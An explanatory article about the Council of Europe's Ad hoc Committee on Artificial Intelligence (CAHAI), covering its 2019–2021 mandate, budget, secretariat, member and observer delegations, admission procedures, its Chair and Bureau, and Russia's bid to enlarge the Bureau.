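# The Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI): members, chair, observers and working methods

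## What was CAHAI, and what was it given to work with?

The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) was a committee of government representatives at the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg. From September 2019 to December 2021, it examined whether the Council should make a legal framework for artificial intelligence and what such a framework might contain. Treaty negotiations began only in 2022, under a successor committee.

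### The Council of Europe and its committees

The Council of Europe was founded in 1949. Its *Programme and Budget 2011* describes its purpose as developing common democratic and legal principles based on the European Convention on Human Rights. The organisation had 47 member states throughout CAHAI's existence and has had 46 since it expelled Russia in March 2022.

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though the two are easy to confuse because the EU has institutions called the "European Council" and the "Council of the European Union". The EU can pass laws that directly bind its 27 members, all of which also belong to the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe has no such power. It works mainly through conventions, which are treaties that bind only the states that choose to join them, and through non-binding recommendations. Jörg Polakiewicz, the organisation's director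 of legal advice, went through these options with CAHAI in July 2020. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020), he pointed out that recommendations go only to member states, whereas states outside the organisation can join a convention. The EU could attend CAHAI meetings and speak but had no vote, while each of its 27 members had one.

The Committee of Ministers, made up of the foreign ministers of all member states, makes the Council of Europe's decisions. The ministers' permanent representatives, ambassadors living in Strasbourg, do most of the work. They meet at least once a week, usually on a Wednesday, and seven "rapporteur groups" of diplomats review the business beforehand, according to europewatchdog.info. The Rapporteur Group on Legal Co-operation (GR-J) reviews legal matters, including CAHAI's.

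The Committee of Ministers creates subordinate expert committees under Article 17 of the Council of Europe's Statute. *Resolution CM/Res(2011)24 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* set out their general rules in CAHAI's time. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 9 November 2011 to replace a resolution of 2005. The main text has 33 paragraphs on such matters as who may attend, how a committee gets its terms of reference and when papers must go out. A first appendix contains 17 articles of procedure, from the agenda and the quorum to the chair and the secretariat, and a short second one deals with travel expenses. CAHAI therefore did not write its general rules and could only ask the Committee of Ministers to amend them or, exceptionally, to waive part of them.

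Two kinds of committee answer directly to the ministers under this resolution. Steering committees plan and steer work in a whole field, and ad hoc committees have "a more focused task". CAHAI was an ad hoc committee with an advisory role. It could study a question, consult, draft and recommend, but it was up to the Committee of Ministers to decide whether to begin negotiations on a convention and whether to adopt one.

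### The mandate

The Committee of Ministers approved CAHAI's terms of reference on 11 September 2019. The Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019) is a later version with small changes. CAHAI's main task was to examine the feasibility and potential elements of "a legal framework for the development, design and application of artificial intelligence". It had to do this after consulting broadly with interested groups outside government, and on the basis of the Council's existing standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

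The term "legal framework" could mean a binding convention, a set of recommendations or some mixture, and at their first meeting the delegates concluded that the choice needed more thought. The ministers did specify that CAHAI had to take into account legal instruments already in force, parallel work in other international organisations, gender equality, social cohesion and the rights of people with disabilities. CAHAI addressed the first half of its mandate with a feasibility study in December 2020 and the second with a paper on possible elements of a legal framework in December 2021.

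Under the general rules, a committee's terms of reference last at most two years, to match the organisation's two-year budget, unless the ministers decide otherwise. They made an exception for CAHAI, whose terms ran for a little under two years and four months, until 31 December 2021, covering the last months of 2019 and the whole 2020–2021 budget period.

CAHAI had one interim deadline. By 31 May 2020 it was to deliver a progress report with specific proposals for further action and, if necessary, for changes to its working methods. The handling of this report shows most clearly how the reporting chain worked. CAHAI approved the text by written procedure, after rounds of written comments from delegations. On 7 July 2020, during the second plenary (a meeting of the whole committee), the Vice-Chair ran the day's session so that the Chair could present the report to the GR-J. The GR-J postponed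 its examination to 15 September, and CAHAI used the interval to update the report with the plenary's decisions. The Committee of Ministers approved it on 23 September, according to the Council of Europe's *Publication of the first progress report of the Ad hoc Committee* (2020).

That was sixteen weeks late. In an overview for its human rights committee, the Council of Europe (2020) attributed the delay to COVID-19. The pandemic did disrupt the calendar, since CAHAI had planned to hold the July plenary in March. But the report had reached the GR-J, the diplomats above CAHAI, by 7 July at the latest, so about eleven of the sixteen weeks passed after CAHAI had finished its work.

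CAHAI also depended on the Committee of Ministers for its own structure. When Russia proposed a larger Bureau, the small elected group that prepared the plenaries, the Chair reminded delegates that only the Committee of Ministers could change the terms of reference.

### The budget

The general rules require terms of reference to come with full information on money and staff, so CAHAI's planned resources are public in some detail. The Council of Europe set aside €113,600 for each of the years 2020 and 2021: €80,000 for plenaries, €19,000 for the Bureau and €14,600 for working groups. The original terms of reference, from September 2019, also included €40,000 for one plenary that year, which brings the total over the committee's life to €267,200. The money was for travel, daily allowances, interpretation, translation and printing. Staff are listed separately, as posts rather than amounts of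 money.

These were plans and not accounts, and the Council of Europe called the original figures indicative. Set against the meetings that the Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page lists, together with the committee's early reports, they look like this:

| | Meetings planned | Meetings held | Budget 2019 | Budget 2020 | Budget 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary | 5 | 6 | €40,000 | €80,000 | €80,000 |
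| Bureau | 4 | 7 | none | €19,000 | €19,000 |
| Working groups | no number fixed | 14 | none | €14,600 | €14,600 |

The budget table in the terms of reference lists 48 "Members", although the Council had only 47 member states, because the figure counts the places the Council paid for. The Council paid travel and subsistence costs for one representative from each member state and a second from the Chair's state, which allowed that country to have someone take part in discussions while the Chair presided. Governments could send as many other people as they liked at their own expense. Outside organisations and non-member states also paid their own costs, and the Council's other bodies used their own budgets.

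These resources were modest. A plenary had €40,000 for three days, or about €830 per funded place even if nothing was spent on interpreters or translators. CAHAI still held more meetings than planned, probably in part because of the pandemic. The second plenary and every Bureau meeting from March 2020 onwards were held online, so they required no flights or hotels. The Committee of Ministers had asked for virtual meetings and written consultations where appropriate, on environmental grounds, months before they became necessary.

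The terms of reference also do not list all of CAHAI's funding. Japan, which attended without a vote, made a voluntary contribution to raise CAHAI's profile. The contribution was to support activities including a publication on CAHAI's work and a video, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2020) on the November 2020 Bureau meeting.

### The secretariat

CAHAI had no staff of its own. Under the general rules, the Secretary General, who heads the Council's staff, provides each committee with a secretary and any other staff and services it needs. The plan for CAHAI in every year was "1A; 0.5B", meaning one post in the A grades, for professional staff, and half a post in the B grades, for support staff.

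Two of the organisation's large departments shared the task. Jan Kleijssen, director for Information Society and Action against Crime, and Patrick Penninckx, who headed the Information Society Department, came from the Directorate General of Human Rights and Rule of Law. Claudia Luciani, director of Human Dignity, Equality and Governance, came from the Directorate General of Democracy. All three were on the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2019) for the first plenary and were still there for the last one, two years later.

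The staff beneath them changed more. At the first plenary, in November 2019, the co-secretaries were Clementina Barbaro and Livia Stoica Becht. By November 2020, Ursula Sticker had joined Barbaro as co-secretary. By the last plenary, the secretary was Kristian Bartholin and the co-secretary was Louise Riondel, according to the participant list of the Council of Europe (2021). Lucy Ancelin, an assistant, is the only person listed under "Secretariat of the CAHAI" in all three years.

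That heading covers six people in 2019, six in 2020 and eight in 2021, against one and a half planned posts. The gap is smaller than it looks, but it is impossible to tell by how much because the lists give names and titles but no working hours. Some of the people plainly had other jobs. Each year at least one came from the Council's counter-terrorism staff, and one of the eight in 2021 was a trainee. They may have helped only during the meeting itself. The plan included a single professional post, but the lists for both 2019 and 2020 include two co-secretaries and a policy adviser. Either these three divided their time between CAHAI and other work, or the Council used more staff time on CAHAI than it had planned.

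The secretariat drafted the meeting reports and prepared documents for discussion. After the first plenary, it had to keep a running survey of the Council's AI work and collect written contributions from delegations on a standard form. It also analysed the answers to a questionnaire on national AI policies, ran the online procedure on applications from would-be observers, and organised the calls for nominations to the working groups. Before the December 2020 plenary, the Chair told it to compile all the comments on the draft feasibility study by chapter and paragraph.

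The secretariat also filled in as chair until one was in place. Kleijssen and Luciani chaired the opening of the first plenary until the members elected a Chair that afternoon, according to the Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019). The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020) on the first meeting of the policy working group shows the secretariat chairing again until the group had its own co-chairs.

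The two directors also spoke on substance, as the rules allow the Secretary General or a representative to make a statement at any time on any subject under discussion. At the Bureau meeting of November 2020, Luciani welcomed the draft study's proposal to combine binding and non-binding instruments. Kleijssen pointed to a resolution in which the Council's Parliamentary Assembly had called for a binding instrument, and took it as a sign that national governments wanted one. That was a generous reading, since the Assembly consists of national parliamentarians, not ministers. It is unclear how much such remarks influenced anyone. Only the members could vote, and the Bureau warned at the same meeting against pre-empting the plenary's decisions.

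### The successors

Kleijssen also told that Bureau meeting that the ministers might find a legal instrument feasible and ask CAHAI itself to prepare it, which would extend its work into 2022. They instead chose a new committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which began on 1 January 2022 with instructions to "establish an international negotiation process" (Council of Europe, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, 2021). Its plenary budget was larger, at €135,800 for three meetings in 2022, but its planned staff was again one A post and half a B post. This suggests that the staffing level was a standard allotment more than a measure of the work.

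The Committee of Ministers adopted the resulting treaty, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, on 17 May 2024. CAI's mandate ended at the end of 2025. On 1 January 2026 a permanent-style committee, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), took over its field, and it first met in April 2026. The Council of Europe's *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2026) names Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain as its Chair and Thomas Schneider of Switzerland as Vice-Chair. Both attended CAHAI's first plenary in 2019.

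## Who sat on the committee, and how were outsiders admitted?

Everyone with a seat at CAHAI could speak, but only the 47 member states could vote. The terms of reference divided everyone else into "participants" and "observers", who differed mainly in how they got their seats. Both groups received the meeting papers and could make proposals, but under the Council of Europe's general rules, their proposals could go to a vote only if a member sponsored them.

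The numbers below come from the Council of Europe's *Composition of the CAHAI* (2021), a factsheet from April of that year.

| | Entities, April 2021 | Vote | Speak | Who paid their costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | 47 | One each | Yes | The Council for one person per state (two for the Chair's state), governments for the rest |
| Council of Europe bodies | 24 | No | Yes | Their own budgets |
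| Observer states | 6 | No | Yes | Themselves |
| International organisations, including EU bodies | 9 | No | Yes | Themselves |
| Partner internet companies and associations | 26 | No | Yes | Themselves |
| Civil society, professional and academic bodies | 17 | No | Yes | Themselves |

The list has 129 entries but only 128 entities, because the European Telecommunications Network Operators' Association (ETNO) appears twice. The factsheet calls these entities "representatives", although many of them sent several people or nobody.

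The right to vote was also of limited use, because an ad hoc committee may vote only on procedural matters. In practice, members differed from other participants mostly in that their objections counted. On non-procedural matters, the committee has to make a unanimous recommendation or, if that proves impossible, a majority recommendation that records the dissenting opinions.

### The member delegations

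The ministers had asked governments to send people of the highest possible rank with recognised expertise in digital governance and the legal implications of AI. Governments interpreted this very differently. The Council of Europe's participant list for the first plenary, in November 2019, has 89 people from 42 states. Sixteen states sent one person and another sixteen sent two. Germany sent six. Spain sent eight, from four ministries and its mission in Strasbourg, and Monaco sent one, but each country had one vote. The list includes no one from Iceland, North Macedonia, San Marino, Ukraine or the United Kingdom.

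Diplomats and foreign ministry officials were the most common representatives, appearing in 22 delegations, and 16 delegations had someone from a justice ministry. Andorra, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Denmark, Romania and Sweden sent only diplomats from their Strasbourg missions. Those from Andorra and Denmark included the ambassadors, who met the request for high-ranking representatives better than the request for expertise.

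The other members had varied backgrounds. Italy sent the secretary general of its data protection authority, Albania an official from the crime analysis department of its state police, and Norway the deputy director of its national security authority. The committee elected Gregor Strojin, a state secretary at Slovenia's justice ministry, as Chair and Peggy Valcke, a law professor sent by Belgium, as Vice-Chair. Lawyers, diplomats and digital policy officials far outnumbered people who build AI systems, judging by job titles.

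Delegates did not have to be civil servants, and governments and companies were less separate than the table suggests. When CAHAI met in February 2021, the Czech delegation included a member of the government's human rights council who was also head of corporate communications at Vodafone in the Czech Republic, according to the Council of Europe's attendance list. The United Kingdom's delegation included David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute. At the first plenary, a manager from Sberbank, a large Russian bank, presented Russia's AI policy together with a ministry official.

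Some people attended in two roles. On the 2019 list, Thomas Schneider appears for both Switzerland and the Council's media committee, and Krista Oinonen for both Finland and the Council's human rights committee.

Russia was a full voting member throughout, as its expulsion came only after CAHAI had ended.

### States without a vote

The terms of reference name five non-member states as participants: Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States. All five already had observer status with the Council of Europe as a whole. Israel did not, so it needed a separate decision. The Council of Europe's *How to become an observer to the CAHAI* explains that a state in this position had to write to the Secretary General, who referred the request to the Committee of Ministers, and that CAHAI had no part in the decision. The ministers admitted Israel on 1 July 2020, according to the Council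 of Europe's *Israel obtains the observer status within the Ad hoc Committee* (2020), five days before the second plenary opened. Israel was formally an observer and the other five were participants, but all six had the same rights, and the factsheet counts them all as observer states.

Several of these states argued for caution about regulation. At the July 2020 plenary, Japan said any framework should be flexible and avoid binding rules, which might create a hostile market and leave countries behind global progress. The United States accepted that human rights should remain at the centre of innovation but warned against stifling it, according to the Council of Europe's meeting report. Catelijne Muller, who had written one of CAHAI's background studies, answered that regulation should stifle irresponsible innovation.

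The same disagreement returned in December 2020, when CAHAI discussed its draft feasibility study. Canada and Israel joined two voting members, the Netherlands and Sweden, in asking for a conclusion that set out options without recommending one. Japan again urged careful thought before any step towards a binding instrument. The United States supported both regulatory and non-regulatory instruments. Under the final text, the framework could include a binding instrument as well as non-binding ones, according to the Council of Europe's full meeting report. That was more open than Belgium or Germany wanted. The non-voting states' influence on this outcome is hard to judge, because the Netherlands and Sweden were asking for the same thing and consensus required their agreement.

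Japan made the most visible effort of the six. Akiko Ejima, a Japanese law professor, gave a keynote speech in July 2020. In December, Japan paid for a public online panel alongside the plenary, with the head of Sony AI among the speakers, according to the Council of Europe's shorter report on that meeting. At the February 2021 plenary, Japan had four representatives, the United States had one diplomat, and Israel had nobody.

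### The EU, the OECD and UNESCO

Three of the nine "international organisations" were EU bodies: the European Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Fundamental Rights Agency. All three attended the first plenary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the UN's cultural and scientific organisation UNESCO and three others sent apologies.

The Commission mainly kept CAHAI informed about the EU AI legislation it was preparing at the same time. In July 2020 it presented its White Paper on AI and said it would next identify high-risk applications and define their operators' duties. In December it told members to expect a legislative proposal in 2021.

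The Commission's plans influenced what some voting members wanted from CAHAI, because its EU states would have to follow both the EU's rules and the Council of Europe's. The Netherlands wanted to leave disinformation to the EU, and Ireland raised the Commission's coming proposal when CAHAI discussed human rights impact assessments.

The Fundamental Rights Agency contributed research. It had studied how public administrations and companies in some EU countries were using AI. In December 2020 it reported that gaps in existing law made the rules hard for AI operators to interpret and apply. It called for legal safeguards, supported by guidelines and impact assessments.

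The OECD had already agreed its own AI principles, and it offered CAHAI its definition of AI. This was useful because the delegates could not settle on one. In February 2021 an OECD official and Marko Grobelnik presented the OECD's work on classifying AI systems. Grobelnik was both a Slovenian member of CAHAI and a member of the OECD group doing that work. CAHAI then told two of its working groups to take it into account.

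UNESCO, which was drafting a global recommendation on the ethics of AI, asked the organisations in the field to complement each other rather than compete. CAHAI's reports contain many such calls for "synergies" but fewer examples of one organisation changing its text because of another.

### The company route

Companies could join CAHAI as observers through an arrangement the Council of Europe already had with the internet industry. Under the terms of reference, observer places were open to "partner internet companies", meaning companies and trade associations that had exchanged letters of partnership with the Council. There were 16 partners in January 2020, when the directors Jan Kleijssen and Claudia Luciani told CAHAI's Bureau that six more were about to become partners: AT&T, Element AI, ICCO, Intel, the internet registry RIPE NCC and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers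 (IEEE). According to the Bureau's report, the Council would "automatically" invite them.

IEEE, a professional body for engineers with more than 423,000 members, had applied for observer status in the ordinary way on 26 October 2019. The Council of Europe's *Admission of observers to the CAHAI* (2020) reproduces its letter. IEEE was one of 14 organisations waiting for a decision (the document lists 15 applications, but two are from the AI Transparency Institute). Once it became a partner, it no longer needed the approval of CAHAI's members.

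Such a route makes sense because companies know how their systems work, and a framework for the "development, design and application" of AI would depend heavily on their compliance. The Committee of Ministers had also approved the arrangement in advance by writing it into the terms of reference. Not all companies opposed regulation. Casper Klynge, a Microsoft vice-president, called for a legal framework when he spoke alongside the Council's Secretary General at the opening of the December 2020 plenary. Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Russia later said that CAHAI had to take account of industry's support for a binding instrument.

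The criticism is that the businesses a framework would regulate could gain admission more easily than the organisations that monitor them. Partner companies did not have to show CAHAI that they were representative or had something to contribute, and no member state could object to a particular company, whereas one objection could block a human rights organisation's application.

In practice, companies did not displace other outside participants. The attendance list for February 2021 includes people from only 8 of the 25 partners, and none from Apple, Google or Intel. It includes people from 7 of the 15 civil society, professional and academic bodies that already had seats. The list covers a single one-day meeting, so it is weak evidence about the whole period. The terms of reference also guaranteed places to two civil society networks: the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions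 and the Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe.

### Applying for a seat

All other organisations had to apply. At its first plenary, CAHAI agreed on three criteria, which the meeting report of the Council of Europe sets out:

- how representative the organisation was;
- what it could contribute to CAHAI's main task, given its background and experience;
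- whether it had worked with the Council of Europe or other international organisations in this field before.

The last criterion favoured organisations that the Council of Europe already knew. The Bureau also accepted that members might weigh any other factor they considered important.

Decisions on admission followed Resolution CM/Res(2011)24. An applicant was admitted if all the committee's members agreed. If they did not, two-thirds of them (32 of 47) could ask for the case to go to the Committee of Ministers. The ministers could then admit the applicant by a vote of two-thirds of everyone entitled to sit, also 32 of 47.

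Both thresholds were fractions of the full membership, not of the votes cast, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. Once one member had objected, 16 states could block an application by not answering. The Bureau wanted CAHAI to decide on each organisation separately, in private, with only member states present.

Twelve new observers had joined by the July 2020 plenary, including the digital rights groups Access Now and Homo Digitalis and the International Bar Association. After CAHAI consulted its members in writing in June, four applicants remained. Three of them addressed the July plenary: Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression; the European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters; and Women at the Table, which works on gender equality. The secretariat then asked members online whether to refer these three applications to the ministers. Fewer than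 32 members said yes, and CAHAI closed the procedure.

The public report does not give reasons, name the objecting states or distinguish opposition from silence. The detailed results are in a restricted document. The reasons are not obvious from the published criteria either. An association of Europe's public broadcasters, for example, would seem to meet a test of representativeness. But the criteria were not binding, and a member could object for reasons of its own.

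The fourth applicant, Together Against Cybercrime (TAC), missed its July hearing because of connection problems. CAHAI heard it in December 2020 with three newer applicants: the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), the International Chamber of Commerce and ALLAI, an AI policy organisation that Muller led. The members admitted those three unanimously, in what ALLAI described as a vote of the heads of delegation, but referred TAC's application to the Committee of Ministers.

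In February 2021 CAHAI admitted the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the European Association of Data Protection Professionals. It referred a third applicant, the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), to the ministers. The outcome of the TAC and CEDEM referrals is unclear. Neither is on the April 2021 factsheet, so the ministers had probably either refused them or not yet decided.

A single objection can still delay an application. In April 2026, CDNET, the committee now responsible for digital technologies, admitted 34 organisations, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Türkiye objected to another applicant, the International Network Against Cyber Hate. CDNET closed the case, reopened it the next day at the request of the Netherlands, failed to agree on a referral and postponed the decision until June. Unlike CAHAI's reports, this report names the states involved.

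### What civil society made of its access

Outsiders could also take part without observer status. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) represented the Conference of INGOs and so did not have to apply. ECNL's *Responsible AI* reports that ECNL attended the first plenary and answered CAHAI's first internal consultation, and it offers to co-ordinate the views of other organisations. Among other things, ECNL requested public registers of the AI systems that public bodies use, and the Conference's representative asked CAHAI for such a register in July 2020. Muller spoke at the first plenary and wrote her study for CAHAI before ALLAI had a seat.

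The organisations admitted to CAHAI were broadly positive. Homo Digitalis told the December 2020 plenary that it was very satisfied with how inclusively CAHAI had drafted the chapter on legal options, and Access Now also supported the work. This praise is weak evidence because it comes from organisations that had been admitted, and Article 19 or Women at the Table might have given a different account.

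The changes to the feasibility study are better evidence. At the same meeting, members agreed to revise the chapter on rights and obligations in response to comments from several bodies that had no vote. AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, had commented on the responsibility of public authorities, the International Bar Association on due diligence, and the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe on the balance between human rights. Observers may also have contributed in the working groups.

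CAHAI's successor, CAI, was more restrictive. Press reports in January 2023 described how it moved the drafting of the convention into a group open only to states that might join the treaty, which left observers with only the plenary sessions. This was partly because CAI was negotiating legal obligations, whereas CAHAI had been writing non-binding advice, and governments have more reason to keep their bargaining positions private when the result will bind them. But civil society lost access to the drafting just when the exact wording began to matter most. Homo Digitalis kept its observer seat, joining CAI in 2022 and later CDNET.

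## Who led CAHAI, and why was the size of its Bureau disputed?

Gregor Strojin of Slovenia chaired CAHAI throughout its existence, with Peggy Valcke of Belgium as Vice-Chair. Both belonged to the Bureau, which had seven elected members and later nine. The Bureau could not decide matters of substance, but it influenced what the other states discussed and when. In CAHAI's first year, Russia asked three times for wider access to the Bureau.

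### The Chair

Candidates for the Bureau could put themselves forward until 11 a.m. on the first day of the November 2019 plenary. According to the Council of Europe's report on the meeting, the members elected Strojin and Valcke for one year, renewable once. By November 2020 Strojin had moved from Slovenia's justice ministry to its Supreme Court, as an adviser to the court's President, but he remained chair. According to the Council of Europe's shorter report on the December 2020 plenary, the members re-elected both of them by acclamation, this time until the end of CAHAI's mandate.

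Strojin told the July 2020 plenary that CAHAI should work in a "fair, inclusive and transparent" way. He meant that all member states should take part in decisions and that the results should reflect the consultations with groups outside government.

In June 2021, Strojin set out the case for a legal framework in slides for a Slovenian conference on digital technology. Strojin (2021), in *AI Regulation*, accepted that existing law already applied to AI, but argued that it had gaps, protected people unevenly and created uncertainty for those developing and using AI. He also said that non-binding rules had "major limitations". He thought the solution would probably be a convention of general principles for all sectors, combined with other binding or non-binding instruments for particular ones. In his view, the convention should not be so detailed that it dated quickly or held back useful innovation.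 Alongside this plan, he listed earlier Council of Europe treaties, including those on data protection, cybercrime and biomedicine.

Much of this wording comes from CAHAI's feasibility study, so the slides are better evidence of how Strojin presented the committee's position than of his personal views. However, their subtitle, "Emerging binding legal instruments", goes a little further than the study, which concluded only that a framework could include a binding instrument.

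The Chair influenced the plenary mainly by steering its debates. In December 2020 CAHAI had two days to go through the draft study's ten chapters, and Strojin kept the discussion moving largely by postponing disagreements. When delegates differed over how to define AI, he suggested keeping the draft's definition and returning to the question in the Legal Frameworks Group, which was to start work in 2021. He reminded them that the same group would develop the chapter on rights and obligations, and that the study was a policy document, not a draft legal framework.

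Strojin was less neutral about the conclusion, which four states wanted to leave open. According to the Council of Europe's full report, Estonia wanted to balance their concerns against the need for a clear message, and Strojin agreed that too many options might prevent CAHAI from delivering anything. He also said the secretariat would record the main national positions and share them with the Legal Frameworks Group. CAHAI adopted the study unanimously on 17 December but left some of the hardest questions for its last year.

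Strojin also had to keep the working groups on schedule. Three weeks before that plenary, the Consultations and Outreach Group was still working on five documents about the planned public consultation. He told its co-chair, Andrey Neznamov of Russia, that the output had to be realistic and achievable with the time and resources available. They agreed on a deadline of 4 December, eleven days away. According to the Council of Europe's report on the meeting, the Bureau also wanted Strojin to help finish the papers, along with its Swiss member and the chair of the policy group. Even so, the plenary decided it needed an extra meeting in February 2021 to discuss the consultation, and asked the Bureau to co-ordinate the remaining work.

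Strojin presented the progress report to the GR-J and wrote to the Secretary General about including CAHAI's work in the Council's four-year strategic framework. He also attended a meeting of the "CAHAI Support Group", an internal think tank of Council staff who worked on AI.

### What the Bureau could do

The general rules barred the Bureau from deciding substantive issues, but the plenary could give it tasks. In November 2019 CAHAI asked the Bureau to survey existing legal instruments and the risks and opportunities of AI, as a basis for the feasibility study. The secretariat hired three consultants to draft the surveys, and the Bureau advised them on what to cover.

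That advice had some effect on the content of the committee's papers. In January 2020 the Bureau asked for the legal survey to focus on instruments from intergovernmental organisations and to look more closely at democracy, elections, freedom of expression and bioethics. It excluded lethal autonomous weapons because national defence is outside the Council of Europe's remit. It also wanted the survey of risks to go beyond individual articles of the European Convention on Human Rights and consider AI's effects on democratic systems, according to the Council of Europe's report on the meeting. The plenary could still disagree, but it would be discussing papers the Bureau had helped plan.

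At a meeting in March 2020, the Bureau also gave states three weeks to comment on the draft progress report and another two to approve the revised text. It agreed that at least one of its members should help lead each working group. At France's suggestion, it said that CAHAI should avoid treating silence as consent wherever possible, according to the Council of Europe's report on the meeting.

The Bureau met seven times. The January 2020 meeting in Strasbourg lasted two days, but most of the later online meetings were scheduled for three hours or less. The Bureau did not meet between 27 March and 23 November 2020.

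The Council of Europe's CAHAI page lists the final nine members. The posts below are the ones they held in November 2020.

| Member | Country | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Gregor Strojin (Chair) | Slovenia | Adviser to the President of the Supreme Court |
| Peggy Valcke (Vice-Chair) | Belgium | Professor of technology and media law, KU Leuven |
| Siiri Aulik | Estonia | Adviser in the public law division, Ministry of Justice |
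| Marco Bellezza | Italy | Innovation adviser to the Minister of Economic Development |
| Marine Kettani | France | Policy officer in the expertise and modernisation service, Ministry of Justice |
| Thomas Schneider | Switzerland | Ambassador and deputy director of the Federal Office of Communications |
| Wolfgang Teves | Germany | Head of the digital strategy division, Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection |
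| Andrei Dinculescu (from 2020) | Romania | Government adviser on AI and connected devices |
| David Leslie (from 2020) | United Kingdom | Ethics theme lead, Alan Turing Institute |

Six of the Bureau's original seven members came from EU states, and the seventh came from Switzerland. At the time, 19 of the Council's 47 member states were outside the EU. No one on the Bureau came from Russia, Türkiye, Ukraine, the Caucasus or the Western Balkan states outside the EU. Four of the seven, including Strojin, worked for justice ministries when they were elected.

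Some of them went on to work for CAHAI's successors. Schneider was chairing CAI in May 2023, while it was negotiating the convention, according to the Council of Europe. Valcke was in Belgium's delegation to the first CDNET meeting in April 2026. The Council of Europe's participant list also describes her as an executive board member of BIPT, Belgium's telecoms regulator.

### The Gender Equality Rapporteur

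CAHAI had a separate Gender Equality Rapporteur, who was not a member of the Bureau. The first plenary approved the role and unanimously appointed Jana Novohradska, who worked in the office of Slovakia's deputy prime minister for investments and informatisation. (The full report on the December 2020 plenary gives her country as the Czech Republic, which appears to be a mistake.)

Novohradska wanted CAHAI to consider gender in data, in algorithms and in the AI workforce. At the July 2020 plenary she said that only 12% of people in the AI sector were women, and that the number was falling. She argued that bias is difficult to prevent in people or machines, but that in AI people can identify, evaluate and, if necessary, remove it. She also supported checks on high-risk systems before their use, because she did not think self-assessment by operators was enough. CAHAI agreed to consider gender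 in every chapter of the study and said that this was not her responsibility alone. In December she was satisfied that the text included a gender perspective but pointed to a lack of gender data.

Her access to the Bureau was less secure. She attended its January 2020 meeting because the plenary had specifically admitted her. In July she asked to take part in future meetings, but she is not on the participant list for the next one, in November. The Bureau therefore prepared the December debate on the study without the person CAHAI had appointed to follow gender issues.

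### Russia's request for a "special status"

On 19 November 2019, as the Bureau elections were ending, the Russian delegation sent CAHAI a letter asking for a "special status" that would let Russia take part in Bureau meetings at its own expense. Russia also offered to lead a working group that would survey national and international AI initiatives, and to involve Neznamov in it. The Bureau held its first meeting that day and asked the Council's lawyers for an opinion on the request for special status, according to the Council of Europe's report on the meeting. It left the working group offer for CAHAI to consider later.

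The next day, the plenary took note of the legal advice and agreed to a broader arrangement. In principle, any member state could attend Bureau meetings without a vote and at its own expense, but CAHAI would decide before each meeting which states to admit. For January 2020, it admitted all five states that had expressed an interest: Armenia, Azerbaijan, the Netherlands, Russia and Spain.

The Council's legal adviser later set out the conditions in writing. The general rules did not prohibit a committee from involving other states in its Bureau's work "exceptionally", provided that:

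- CAHAI agreed by consensus, meaning that no member objected;
- all members had the same opportunity to attend;
- the additional states did not become Bureau members or have their expenses paid;
- the Bureau could reserve parts of its meetings for elected members;
- the general rules still applied, so that the Bureau took no decisions on substance.

The requirement of equal treatment ruled out a special status for Russia alone, and the consensus requirement gave every member a veto. Some governments had already expressed concerns about the arrangement in the GR-J on 16 January 2020, and the GR-J had the secretariat pass these on to the Bureau. The Bureau's report does not name the governments or give their reasons.

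The meeting went ahead on 23 and 24 January. Each of the five states could send one person, who could give a ten-minute presentation on domestic law and join the discussion of the feasibility study, the consultations and the progress report. The guests could not attend when the Bureau discussed the next plenary's agenda, applications from observers or its own future meetings.

Their contributions were modest. The Netherlands asked for the study to examine AI's effects on rights under the European Convention, Armenia raised data protection, and Spain raised new digital rights. Russia and Azerbaijan offered resources and facilities for consultations. These countries could have made most of their points at a plenary or in writing, but attending let them comment while the consultants' surveys were still in outline. Spain's representative, Mario Hernández Ramos, later became Chair of CAI.

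### From seven members to nine

The arrangement lasted for only one meeting. CAHAI had to renew it by consensus at a plenary but held none before the Bureau met online in March 2020, so only elected members took part.

At the July 2020 plenary, Russia proposed changing CAHAI's terms of reference to enlarge the Bureau. It argued that this would let all interested countries contribute more actively, make the Bureau more representative and help CAHAI develop a truly common European approach. Germany, which already had a seat, supported the proposal, as did Spain, Armenia and Azerbaijan.

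Andorra objected to how Russia planned to pay for a larger Bureau. To avoid extra costs for the Council, some Bureau members would have had to cover their own expenses while others did not. The concern was reasonable for a small state, because a larger Bureau would not be more representative if only some governments could afford the new seats. The Czech Republic preferred to keep the Bureau at its existing size and said other states should contribute through the working groups, according to the Council of Europe's report on the plenary.

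The case for enlarging the Bureau was stronger on representation than on participation. The original Bureau's members came overwhelmingly from EU states, but every CAHAI member could already speak at plenaries, and CAHAI was about to invite nominations for its working groups, which would do much of the drafting. A Bureau with room for "all interested countries" might also have become too large to prepare meetings efficiently.

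Since only the Committee of Ministers could enlarge the Bureau, Russia also asked the plenary to let additional states attend the next Bureau meeting, as in January. The secretariat reminded delegates of the concerns in the GR-J and of the need for consensus. The Czech Republic said that CAHAI should wait until the ministers had decided on enlargement. This one objection ended the practice for the time being, although four states had just spoken in favour of a bigger Bureau.

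By November 2020 the ministers had agreed to a limited increase in the Bureau, from seven members to nine. Dinculescu and Leslie took the new seats and introduced themselves at the Bureau meeting on 23 November. None of the five states that had attended in January received either seat. The reports on the November meeting and the December plenary name the winners but don't list other candidates or vote totals. A separate document, CAHAI(2020)22, deals with the elections.

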